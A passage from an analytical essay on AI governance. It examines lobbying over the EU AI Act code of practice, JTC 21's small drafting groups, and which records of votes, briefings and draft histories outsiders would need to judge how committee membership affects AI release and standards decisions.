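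The two campaign groups argue that privileged access let companies weaken the code. The chairs described the third draft as more streamlined and said they had drawn on comments from all kinds of participants. Both accounts could be true, since a chair can agree to a shorter list for clarity even when a company asked for it to save money.

The chairs' own expertise is another possible explanation. Several worked on severe risks from advanced AI, and could have decided on their own that discrimination depends mostly on how a business uses a model. The Act also defines systemic risk in terms of the capabilities of the most powerful models, and much weaker software can discriminate. A group of employment lawyers might have read the same definition more broadly. If so, membership affected the text through the choice of chairs, whom critics of industry would probably have considered independent.

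The companies also had power outside the workshops because they could refuse to sign the code. A code that nobody signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so the chairs had to consider what providers would accept. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta's refusal is evidence that the large companies didn't get everything they wanted, although a company can win several concessions and still refuse.

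Outsiders can compare the code's drafts because the Commission published them, but to test the lobbying explanation they would need to match each change to the people who had asked for it. The campaign groups' account would become much more convincing if providers had asked at a workshop for discrimination to be moved and no other group had supported the request, and less convincing if academics had made the same request in writing.

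### Small drafting groups at JTC 21

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed who did much of JTC 21's drafting without changing the committee's membership. Their technical board, which oversees the whole standards programme, asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish six of its most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. The board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without a final vote if it passed its public enquiry.

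ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups raised concerns, and that JTC 21's chair prepared an implementation plan with the convenors and project leaders to take account of them. ETUC's newsletter doesn't describe the concerns or the plan in detail. Some experts probably worried that they would have less influence commenting on a finished text than helping to write it. The people who wrote the plan already held leading posts, so they had less to lose from the change than ordinary members did.

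A small group of experienced people can save time and may write a clearer text than a large one, but if its members are drawn from those already active, the group also reflects who chose to take part earlier.

National bodies can reject a draft standard even when the active experts agree on it. On 14 October, the day the technical board's meeting began, a working group unanimously approved its draft on quality management, which became the first AI Act standard to reach its enquiry. The national bodies voted it down at that stage, so it couldn't use the shortcut.

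That defeat suggests a risk with small groups, though it isn't evidence against them, since a full working group had agreed the text. A few experts who think alike will reach agreement sooner, but the countries may then disagree with them. However, experienced drafters might be better than newcomers at guessing what the countries will accept.

For each of the six delayed standards, one could compare the text a small group received with the text it sent back. This would be better evidence than comparing different committees, because the subject and the parent committee stay the same. But the board picked these drafts because they were late, and they were probably late partly because people disagreed about them. A deadline can also lead any group to delete a disputed requirement. Comparing the six with other drafts that full working groups wrote under the same deadline would help account for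 the deadline's effect, but not much for how the board picked the drafts.

### What outsiders would need

None of these cases can establish how much membership matters, and in most of them the missing information already exists in somebody's files.

| Record | What it would help to establish | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Members, employers and dates of service | Whether decisions change when a certain kind of member joins or leaves | Names for OpenAI's committee, Anthropic's trust and the code's chairs; no list for JTC 21 |
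| Briefings | Whether different members would have seen the same evidence | OpenAI's published test results, but not what the committee read |
| Votes and recusals | Whether one member could have changed the result | The split on OpenAI's board in 2023; no votes on releasing a model |
| Dissents | Why members disagreed | Occasional statements by former members |
| Draft histories, with comments and their authors | Whose requests changed the text | The code's drafts; JTC 21's enquiry drafts and finished standards |

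Even without names, a vote count can show whether replacing one member could have changed a decision. Suppose releasing Astra required a majority of the four people then on OpenAI's committee. If they had voted 4–0 for release, replacing any one of them would not have changed the result. If the vote had been 3–1, replacing one of the three who voted for release could have stopped it.

Measuring a critic's effect on a committee from its decisions alone would take far too long. If a committee delayed 20% of releases before the critic joined and 40% afterwards, researchers would need about 80 decisions from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting even a change that large at the usual 5% significance level. No AI company makes major releases often enough to provide that many decisions in a reasonable time. Individual votes are more informative because, as in the FDA studies, researchers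 can compare members who judged the same product on the same evidence.

A list of votes would miss some of a committee's influence. If executives know the members will reject a certain kind of model, they may never propose releasing it, so a strict committee could have a record of approving everything. To capture this influence, a company would also have to record the releases it withdrew or changed before the committee met. GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example.

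Standards bodies could provide a large sample much sooner. The enquiry on quality management alone produced 1,288 comments. If CEN and CENELEC published each comment with the commenter's interest category and the working group's response, researchers could compare how often the group accepted requests from companies and from civil society. They would have to separate requests to change requirements from wording corrections, because full-time standards staff probably submit more of the corrections that nobody opposes.

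The case for confidentiality is stronger for some of these records than for others. An account of why a safeguard failed could help an attacker, but a vote count published six months after a release would not. Publishing names with votes might make members less frank or tempt them to dissent for the sake of their reputations. JTC 21 could avoid most of these effects by publishing members' interest categories without their names.

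The outside assessors that OpenAI hired in November may fill part of the gap on briefings. ITPro reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. If their reports are published in full, readers can compare the findings with OpenAI's stated reasons for a release and ask whether the committee saw them before the model was released.
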